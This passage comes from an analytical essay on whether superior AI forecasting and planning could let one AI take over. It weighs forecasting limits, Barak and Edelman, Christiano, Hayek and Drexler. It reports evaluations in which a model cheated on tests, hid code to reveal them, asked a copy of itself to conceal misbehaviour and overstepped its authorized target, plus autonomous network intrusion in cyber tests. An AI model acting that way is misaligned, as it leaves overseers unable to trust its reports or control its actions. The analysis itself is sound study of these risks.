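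Other limits come from missing facts. Brenner's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake. Even the best reasoning could not have replaced the missing photographs, but it might have kept the analysts from treating a lack of precedent as near-proof. More surveillance would reduce errors caused by missing facts, so a government that wanted better forecasts from its AI would have a reason to collect more data.

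Rare events are difficult to predict even when the facts are available. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting some things, including political revolutions. In the city simulator, Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast events with true probabilities of up to 5%. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less, so some of this error can clearly be reduced.

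Ordinary tests barely detect errors in small probabilities. Saying 5% when the truth is 1.5% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0012 on average, although the difference could decide whether a government spends billions on a precaution. Experience is also slow to correct such a forecast. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is a 37% chance that a century will pass without one, and even at 2% a year there is a 13% chance. An AI could therefore be wrong about such a risk by a factor of two for a hundred years without anyone being able to prove it.

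Questions decades ahead have the same problem with feedback. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) adds that people who practise on short-term questions may pick up habits that mislead them on long-term ones, such as assuming things will change slowly. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may share the same sources and habits, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

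AI progress has already provided one test of such habits. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Since the experts did better, much of the superforecasters' error was avoidable, which is some evidence that elite forecasters are not near the limit on every subject. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitics, though, where the record looks closer to what they would expect. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

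### When people react

Weather doesn't respond to forecasts. As Brenner remarks, carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain, but governments watch one another and adjust. A published forecast can therefore change the event it is about. If g(p) is the probability of the event once everyone has heard the forecast p, the forecast is accurate only when

g(p) = p

Suppose a famine has a 90% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and higher published forecasts bring more aid, so that a forecast of p makes the chance g(p) = 0.9 − 0.75p. A published forecast of 90% would be wrong, because the aid it attracted would cut the chance to about 23%. The accurate forecast is 51%. If donors instead did nothing until the forecast passed 50% and then cut the risk to 10%, no published forecast could be accurate, however intelligent the forecaster. Any forecast up to 50% would leave the risk at 90%, and any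 higher forecast would cut it to 10%.

More than one forecast can be accurate when publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run if the public forecast is 5%, and a 98% chance if the forecast is 98%, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are accurate, so whoever publishes one also chooses how likely a run is. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.048 for the 5% forecast and 0.020 for the 98% forecast, so a system rewarded only for accuracy would do better by publishing the forecast that makes a run likely.

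Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who makes a similar point that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you force them to be there. An AI with great power could make the world easier to predict by controlling more of it. Its superior forecasts would then be partly a result of its power, but the singleton argument depends on the AI forecasting better before it has that power.

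One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops this approach formally. In the famine example, the forecaster would give one probability of famine if donors send aid and another if they don't. Both can be accurate whatever the donors decide, as long as the forecast affects the famine only through the aid.

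Keeping forecasts private avoids some of these loops, but people can also react to the forecaster. Those who know that a powerful AI is watching may hide information or plant false information. They can even choose at random. If a smuggler picks between two routes by tossing a fair coin, no forecaster without access to the coin can do better than 50%, however capable it is. (Rivals who plan against the AI more systematically are a problem for premise 2.)

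### How much a small edge is worth

Perhaps AI will end up only slightly better than the best human forecasters. Believers in premise 1 can answer that a slight edge is enough if the AI can use it many times. If other people offer even odds on a series of independent events that each have a true chance of 55%, forecasting 55% instead of 50% improves the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2475. It would take about 3,100 such events to have an 80% chance of showing statistically that the 55% forecasts were better.

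The same forecaster could get rich long before that. The Kelly fraction, the share of one's money that gives the fastest long-run growth, is 2q − 1 for bets at even odds, or 10% here. The average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

After 1,000 bets, this adds up to about 5, and e⁵ is about 150. The typical gambler therefore multiplies the original stake about 150 times, though about 6% of such gamblers would still lose money. So AI and humans can look nearly equal on a benchmark even when the difference between them matters a great deal in practice.

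Alexander met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a gain of about 57,000 times. About 2,200 bets like those in the example would typically be enough to produce that gain. But when Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again, the founder said no. The AI had already made the easiest profits, and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Bet size is also a limit, because a 10% stake grows from $3.50 to $200,000 as the balance grows from $35 to $2 million, and in many small markets a $200,000 bet would move the price until the advantage disappeared. Stock markets can absorb much larger bets, and another firm told Alexander that it was beating them by 25%, but he said this could be luck.

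Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while their average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. Trading results also depend on timing and bet size, so this is a poor measure of forecasting ability, but it is a reason for caution about founders' stories of success on Kalshi.

The compounding argument is strongest for a company or an AI that makes thousands of similar small decisions and can reinvest what it gains. A ruler's biggest decisions are fewer and rarely independent. Someone who is right 55% of the time instead of 50% averages only half a correct decision more out of every ten, and getting nine decisions right would not make up for a tenth that led to nuclear war.

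### What will happen, and what would happen if one acted

Nearly all forecasts in tournaments are passive, such as whether a party will win or a country will default. A ruler mostly needs to know what would follow from a tax cut or a ceasefire offer compared with doing something else. Lee and colleagues cite an argument by Tetlock and two co-authors that forecasts conditional on a policy matter most to decision-makers, but that nobody can settle them in the real world. Whether or not a government cuts a tax, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had made the other choice.

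Even a correct conditional forecast can be misleading about causes. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad. In an invented example, the economy is bad before half of elections. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad the following year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy is then 53% after a Democratic victory and 33% after a Republican one. Because the winner has no effect on the economy in this example, a voter who chose a party based on these accurate forecasts would be making a mistake.

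Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander about a partial solution, which is to add other variables to the forecast, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method still fails if an important variable is missing.

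*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) provides evidence that systems trained to predict do not automatically learn what an action would do. Bai tested AI models that forecast series of numbers. On two physical systems whose controls were set at random, the models' forecasts moved only a fifth to a half as much as they should have when someone changed the controls. In other tests, where the data were sufficient to work out the effect, a standard statistical method recovered all of it, while two of the AI models recovered 75% and 34%. Bai could read much of the correct effect from the models' internal states, even though their forecasts did not reflect it. Further training closed more than half of the gap with little harm to ordinary forecasts, so this looks like a fault of current training, at least where the data are sufficient to work out the effect.

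Language models have similar trouble. In the June 2026 pilot of *ForecastBench-Sim*, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much less accurate when the question included a real change to the game, but their accuracy barely changed when it included an empty condition. In the later version, the researchers revealed one true fact about a FreeCiv game's future and asked each question again. When the fact should have made a clear difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

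The models did better in the simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues told them that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would then catch the disease. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models were generally more accurate. But the prompt gave the vaccine's effectiveness, and people understand how vaccines slow an epidemic better than they understand how most political decisions produce their effects.

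Unlike a tournament forecaster, a ruler can run experiments. An AI in charge could try a policy in randomly chosen districts and compare the results. Narayanan and Kapoor think such learning has hard limits, because experiments on people and institutions cause social harm and societies won't allow them to expand quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that future systems may need much less data, and that ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. Conversations alone are only observations, so they have the same problem as the election forecast. An AI could get around this by varying its advice at random and seeing what people did next. It can't run that kind of experiment on a war or a new constitution, because it can't give one to a random part of a country and withhold it from the rest.

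## Whether better forecasts become better long-range plans

An AI that could give an accurate probability for every event would still have to decide what to do. Premise 2 is that better forecasts lead to better long-range plans, even against opponents who are also planning.

### From a forecast to a plan

A planner lists possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, chooses one, carries it out, and revises the plan when the results come in. In the textbook version, it chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

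EV(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × value(outcome)

Forecasting skill improves only the probabilities in this formula. Someone who could perfectly predict the results of an air strike on Cuba in 1962 would have been of limited use to President Kennedy unless somebody had also thought of a naval blockade.

Planners tend to overestimate the option that looks best, and the more options they compare, the larger the overestimate tends to be. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose a government compares 100 equally good policies, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the policy that looks best will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With three policies, the figure is about 0.85. An AI that examines hundreds of options in a day is more exposed to this error than a committee that considers three, so the results of its plans will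 fall further short of its predictions unless it lowers its estimates to compensate.

Errors also build up once the plan is under way. A plan with 20 steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if any one failure ruins it. Halving the failure rate of every step raises this to 60%. If the planner instead keeps the original failure rate but notices four out of five failures and can retry those steps once, each step works 98.8% of the time and the plan succeeds about 79% of the time, so in this example catching mistakes helps more than halving them.

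A planner can repair only the mistakes it can see and undo. For example, a company can withdraw a bad advertisement, but a conspirator whose first message reaches the police can't try again.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured performance on a similar chain, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If the steps had been independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would mean a success rate of about 96% per step, so a system can be very reliable at each step and still usually fail to complete the whole chain.

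### What strategy is supposed to deliver

Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers are intelligence amplification (improving AI, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Five of these provide resources, such as money, weapons, human helpers and stolen computing power. The other, strategizing, is the ability to plan for distant goals, and Bostrom expects it to let an AI overcome intelligent opposition. An AI that could break into every bank might still lose if it acted too early and governments switched it off.

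Planning against an opponent is much harder than in the 20-step example, where the steps failed at random, because an opponent looks for the step most likely to fail. If the opponent has five plausible replies to each of ten moves, there are almost ten million possible sequences, and the planner can't prepare for each one separately. It needs moves that work reasonably well against most replies. The strong version of premise 2 is that an AI could do this so well that opponents would lose even if they knew what they were facing.

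### The case for diminishing returns

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue against this idea. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt that it will gain much of an advantage in strategy.

They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Work on a short-term goal produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a set of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it.

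People will have AI too, so Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has long-term goals to people helped by AIs that have only short-term ones. They argue that humans would lose control only if (1) a powerful AI with long-term goals exists and (2) in several key fields, only AIs with such goals are powerful, so that any country or company without them falls badly behind. They call the second condition Hypothesis 2 and make six claims that bear on it.

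Claim 1 is that extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon lengthens. Forecasting error grows the further ahead one predicts, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule, such as using the seasonal average to predict the weather.

The comparison with weather is less convincing for plans than for forecasts. Weather returns to its average, but money, technology and allies can accumulate for decades, and a planner who has plenty of them can benefit in a crisis ten years from now without having predicted which crisis it would be. Barak answered a similar objection by saying that simple rules capture most of what is predictable in the long run. "Gather resources" is a simple rule, but an AI would follow it better than its rivals mainly by making thousands of better short-term decisions, and people with short-term AIs could get help with those decisions too.

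Barak and Edelman also cite evidence about human leaders from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table shows how far each group's average score was above the general average and what its members earned.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
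| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Heads of companies with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above average. But leaders score below doctors, even though the heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors do.

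This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores rise with the size of the company, which suggests that ability helps. People selected for many traits at once also average lower on each trait than people selected for that trait alone. Suppose success depends equally on 16 independent traits, such as stamina, charm and the ability that army tests measure. The top 0.1% of people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.4/√16, or about 0.84, on each trait, which is almost exactly what the heads of large companies score. On this reading, test intelligence is a small part of leadership, as Barak and Edelman believe, but an AI might surpass people in many of the other parts too. The data also can't show how a mind far outside the human range would perform.

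### An AI adviser or an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical ways of running a company with AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains its suggestions in terms that managers can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy, which might be justifiable only through a huge tree of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess. The owners would have to follow it blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in a world as noisy as ours, and doubt that sensible boards would accept them.

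Claim 2 is that even if a long-term AI had superior skills, engineers might be able to extract them as modules with only short-term goals. One example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It inspired parts of Stockfish, a more conventional program that reportedly now beats programs trained the way AlphaZero was. A second argument for the claim is that checking an idea is usually easier than discovering it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although the best physicists took many years to discover it.

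Limiting an adviser to suggestions that managers can check works well for a bridge or a proof. But Barak and Edelman define a long-term strategy as one that nobody can assess before trying it, so this limit would rule out the best long-range plans. Their position therefore depends on claim 1, since losing unexplainable strategies does no harm if they bring no benefit.

The remaining claims are about how companies build AI. Claim 3, that hardware limits what a system can gain by rewriting its own software, bears mainly on premise 4. Claim 4 concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If the reward comes only at the end and any step may lead to a dead end, the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as the chance of success did in the 20-step plan. With a 5% risk per step, 36% of attempts reach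 the end of a 20-step task, but only 0.6% reach the end of a 100-step task. A government also can't rerun a war to try something else, the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position.

Claim 5 is that developers will therefore train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. Claim 6 is that long-term goals won't reliably emerge from such training unless they also help with the short-term objective. For example, a language model could make its own text very easy to predict by writing "blah" repeatedly. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, didn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately and used text that people wrote.

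Barak and Edelman's 2022 claim that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings is now out of date. It has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a computer can check answers in both fields, and reinforcement learning remains hard to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Barak and Edelman drew their line between short-term and long-term work in a similar place.

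### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with parts of the essay but was not convinced by its case against Hypothesis 2. He thought Barak and Edelman considered only one way long-term goals might arise, in which people want superior long-range plans and train AI to produce them. He described two others that could happen even if the AI was worse than people at long-range planning.

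In one scenario, a business uses an AI to write software. The business could reward the AI for decisions that look sensible to a reviewer, but rewarding good results, such as few complaints from users, is likely to work better. Rewarding results also encourages the AI to write software that hides complaints. Months later, the business discovers the tampering and adds it to the training data as an example of what not to do. The AI may then learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid anything people will eventually discover. In the second case, it has started to care about the distant future, although the business only wanted good code.

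This could happen through selection alone. Christiano imagines that 5% of systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. Suppose that developers catch and discard 90% of the short-term systems for tampering, but only 10% of the long-term ones, which are more patient. Long-term systems would then make up 32% of those left after one round and 81% after two.

Christiano's other mechanism is deceptive alignment. An AI that already has any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, so that training won't change the goal. A great many long-term goals would therefore produce good behaviour in training, but very few short-term ones would. He guessed a 40% chance of serious trouble from tampering and a 25% chance from deception.

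Those defending the essay's position answered that misaligned AI hurts the company that uses it, much as a dishonest employee does, so companies would take precautions. They added that people would still have useful short-term AIs unless deception occurred almost every time. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be a much smaller problem, but pointed out that people might be unable to tell which systems were deceiving them.

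There is now some evidence for the beginning of the tampering story. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that people had caught this behaviour, but warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

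The next model has fewer visible faults. In one evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for the newer model. Training may have fixed the problem, or it may have taught the model to be careful when someone might be testing it, and one would expect this result in either case. These results don't show that either model has long-term goals.

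If Christiano is right, people could lose control to AIs that are mediocre strategists. This possibility makes premise 6 more plausible, but it isn't evidence for premise 2 and barely affects the claim about diminishing returns.

### Superhuman play in closed games

People who expect machines to be better strategists than humans can cite board games. Computers passed the best humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, often with moves that experts understood only afterwards. Chess also casts doubt on the idea that people with AI advisers can keep up. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

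But a chess player can see the whole board, the rules never change, and the loser can't call in allies. AlphaZero could also play millions of practice games against itself. The newer benchmark ARC-AGI-3 removes one of these advantages, because a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. So an AI no longer needs to know the rules in advance, at least in a small world that it can explore safely, but a world with rival powers is large and dangerous to explore.

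### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures progress on longer tasks with the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, and the AI may need much less time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, then fits a curve relating each AI's success rate to the time the professionals took.

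The horizon has grown faster than many experts expected. The longest was about five hours in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from that month of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of the likely range. By March the forecast seemed much too low. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

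The growth rate is better established than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. How cheating is scored can matter even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

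Strategists plan for periods much longer than a week. If an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work and completes half of all 40-hour tasks, it will complete about 3% of five-week tasks and practically no year-long ones. But if the current trend continued, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Someone who thinks AI will never carry out year-long projects needs a reason to expect the trend not to continue.

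One possible reason is that the trend comes mostly from tasks in software and related fields with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Choosing what to do and judging whether a plan is good are large parts of strategy, so these failures are stronger evidence against premise 2 than success on long coding tasks is for it.

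Running a business is closer to strategy, because each decision affects later ones. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, even though nobody in the simulation was trying to ruin the business. Often the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the failures still illustrate the 20-step problem, because small mistakes did lasting damage when the model didn't notice and repair them.

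### The hardest simulated network

Hacking a well-defended network requires a long plan in a setting that other people designed to defeat it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network, the hardest AISI had built. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the 32-step network from April, it had no deliberately planted way in.

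GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but even that would be well above the 3 out of 10 that the best model managed on an easier network in April.

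The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. This is the "revise" part of planning, and models appear to be getting better at it quickly. The security company Irregular tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including adapting its plan and recovering from failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate set that uses real software and hardware.

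The Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of a security team matters most for premise 2. The network's designers had tried to anticipate an attacker's moves, but nobody could respond to them, so a failed attempt only lost the attacker time. If each of 20 steps had carried a 5% risk of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success would have dropped back to 36%, however good the attacker was at repairing its mistakes. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly all the passive networks.

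Barak and Edelman could also say that the result fits their view. They class hacking as a skill of engineers rather than leaders, because anyone can check whether a break-in worked. They expect defenders to use similar AI to find and close the same holes. The owner of such a network could have run GPT-6.2 Astra against it first, for less than $200 per run.

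## Whether one planner would outdo many

Premise 3 is that an AI able to out-plan any single company or government would also do better than all of them planning at once. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century over a similar question about planning by a government ministry.

### The case for a single planner

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), sets out Bostrom's account of why large human organisations waste effort. Members look after their own interests, which is harder to spot in a big group, and information slows down as it passes through more levels of management. If a company has six levels and loses 10% of the remaining effort at each, only 53% of the original effort serves the company's aims. If an AI lost 1% at each level, the figure would be 94%.

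The parts of an AI could all have the same goals, so none would have a reason to divert money, leak secrets or defect to a rival. They would also have less to bargain about. Two companies can spend months on a deal that would benefit both, because each hides the worst terms it would accept, while two departments of one AI could compare figures. The parts could also share a memory. Training a thousand people takes years, but an AI that had learned a job once could make a thousand copies of itself as soon as it had the hardware.

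These are advantages over human institutions but not over another AI with the same structure, so they help a single planner only if its rivals are still mostly human or can't work together.

### The arms race

Bostrom stresses that a singleton could solve coordination problems, which is another argument for unity. For example, two countries might each have to decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives invented values for each result, with country A's first.

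| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained. A singleton could make refraining the better choice in both cases by imposing a 2-point penalty on anyone who builds. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a future race to colonize space, which could use up resources that everyone would have wanted to preserve.

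But rivals can sometimes cooperate without a ruler, because they face each other repeatedly. Suppose the countries play this game every year, each values a point next year at 90% of a point now, and each would respond to a breach by building for ever. Cheating then benefits a country only if it stays secret for at least seven years, so a decent inspection treaty would be enough to deter it, unless one secret breach could win the whole contest. In that case the victim would have no later round to retaliate in.

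The arms race shows why people might want a singleton, but not that a single planner would beat everyone else. The same incentives would, however, give the planner one advantage in a contest. Countries that wanted to resist a powerful AI would face the same table, with "trade with the AI" in place of "build". Each would gain by trading and leaving the others to resist. Bostrom also says that a singleton could have its own drawbacks, such as extra layers of bureaucracy, and leaves open whether they would outweigh the gains from coordination.

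### Knowledge that nobody has all of

The best-known argument against a single planner comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic if somebody knew all the available resources, techniques and preferences, but that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory. A shipper knows which cargo vessel will sail half empty next week, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. A central planner has to rely on statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

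Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers around the world then use less tin or switch to substitutes, without knowing why the price rose. Each person needs only the price and their local knowledge.

Some of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready without being able to write down a rule for it. Other knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new kind of product before someone offers it, and Hayek thought that managers found cheaper methods only through a constant struggle to keep costs down. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) therefore traces the limit on planning to the nature of knowledge, so a more efficient ministry would not remove it.

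### What computers changed

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had begun it around 1920 by arguing that if the state owned all the factories and machines, there would be no market in them, and so no prices for comparing production plans. As *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error. If factories ask for 12 million tonnes of steel and the mills offer 10 million, the board raises the price until the two amounts match. By the 1960s Lange thought that an electronic computer could solve the supply and demand equations directly, and he described the market as an old-fashioned computing device. He conceded, however, that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer.

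Computers have since become far faster. An economy with 10 million products could be described by a table showing how much of each product goes into making every other. A machine that does a billion billion calculations per second could solve the resulting equations by the standard method in about 11 minutes. Even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue, according to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning. But the table would have 100 trillion entries. Although most would be zero, someone would have to find out the rest, and they change whenever a machine breaks or a supplier finds a better method. More computing power therefore answers the computational part of the objection but not Hayek's part.

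*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) returns to computation in a more recent attempt to show that planning is impossible. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible economy and objective, whether some allocation of resources would achieve the objective. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a planner deals with only one economy and can settle for a good plan. Similarly, programmers often find endless loops even though no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running.

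AI can also partly answer Hayek's objection, because it doesn't need statistics. It could read the shipper's messages, follow the sensors on every machine and ask the baker questions. Ordinary machine learning can forecast demand where buying habits change slowly. It's harder to see how more data would make people honest, since factory managers who expect to receive materials according to their stated needs will overstate those needs. An AI also can't collect facts that don't exist yet, though it could run experiments to create some of them. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central planning with planning by several centres, but its experiment covers the allocation of known resources and does not yet include discovery, where Hayek's argument is strongest.

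Using AI to run an economy would also make it more complicated to plan. With the standard method, planning for ten times as many products takes about 1,000 times as much calculation. Businesses run by AI could revise their plans every minute and try to anticipate the planner's next decision. If together they had as much computing power as the planner, the planner could not simulate them all in detail faster than they acted. But a planner that owned all these AIs could read their records directly, which it can't do with a baker's manual skill.

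Hayek was arguing against a single plan for the whole economy, so the knowledge problem is a strong objection to an AI that manages everything. It is a fairly weak objection to an AI that only keeps the top position, because a singleton that enforced peace and left business to markets would need far less local knowledge. An AI still on its way to power could also buy what it needed at market prices.

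### Superhuman services without a single agent

Superhuman ability might not have to belong to a single planner. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes spreading it over many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One task would be to develop new services, so AI could keep improving AI without any system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, while none pursued anything beyond its current job.

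Drexler sees an extraordinarily weak case for assuming that such a collection of services would amount to one big agent. Services can compete for a task, or one can criticize a plan that another proposes, and a client who distrusts one service can go to its competitor. There is also no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one. Drexler thinks collusion is avoidable, because a service that always turns the same input into the same output can't negotiate with other services.

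Drexler also expected efficiency to keep services narrow. A well-designed translation system would have no spare ability to plan a route, just as a race car has no room for a busload of passengers. This expectation has not held up well. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the UK's hardest simulated network, also turned a major mathematical proof into a form that a computer could check. Developers have found it worthwhile to build one general model and use it for almost everything. Much of that use is still for bounded tasks, so Drexler's description fits how people use AI better than how they build it.

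The main reply to Drexler is that agents with a unified purpose may outcompete services. Someone who wants a translation needs only a translation service, but someone who wants to get rich would gain more from an agent that looked for any way to make money and needed little supervision. Such an agent could also be faster. Suppose a project passes through 20 services that each take one minute, and a person spends ten minutes checking each result. The project takes 220 minutes, compared with 20 for an agent that nobody checks. However, the agent's uncaught mistakes can ruin a long plan.

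Drexler grants that people could combine services into a single agent, that competition might produce one nobody intended, and that bad actors could set an AI to accumulate wealth without limit. But he expects these agents to appear in a world that already has superhuman services, so their opponents would not be defenceless. If he is right about that order, premise 3 becomes considerably harder to satisfy.

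### One agent for everyone, or one each

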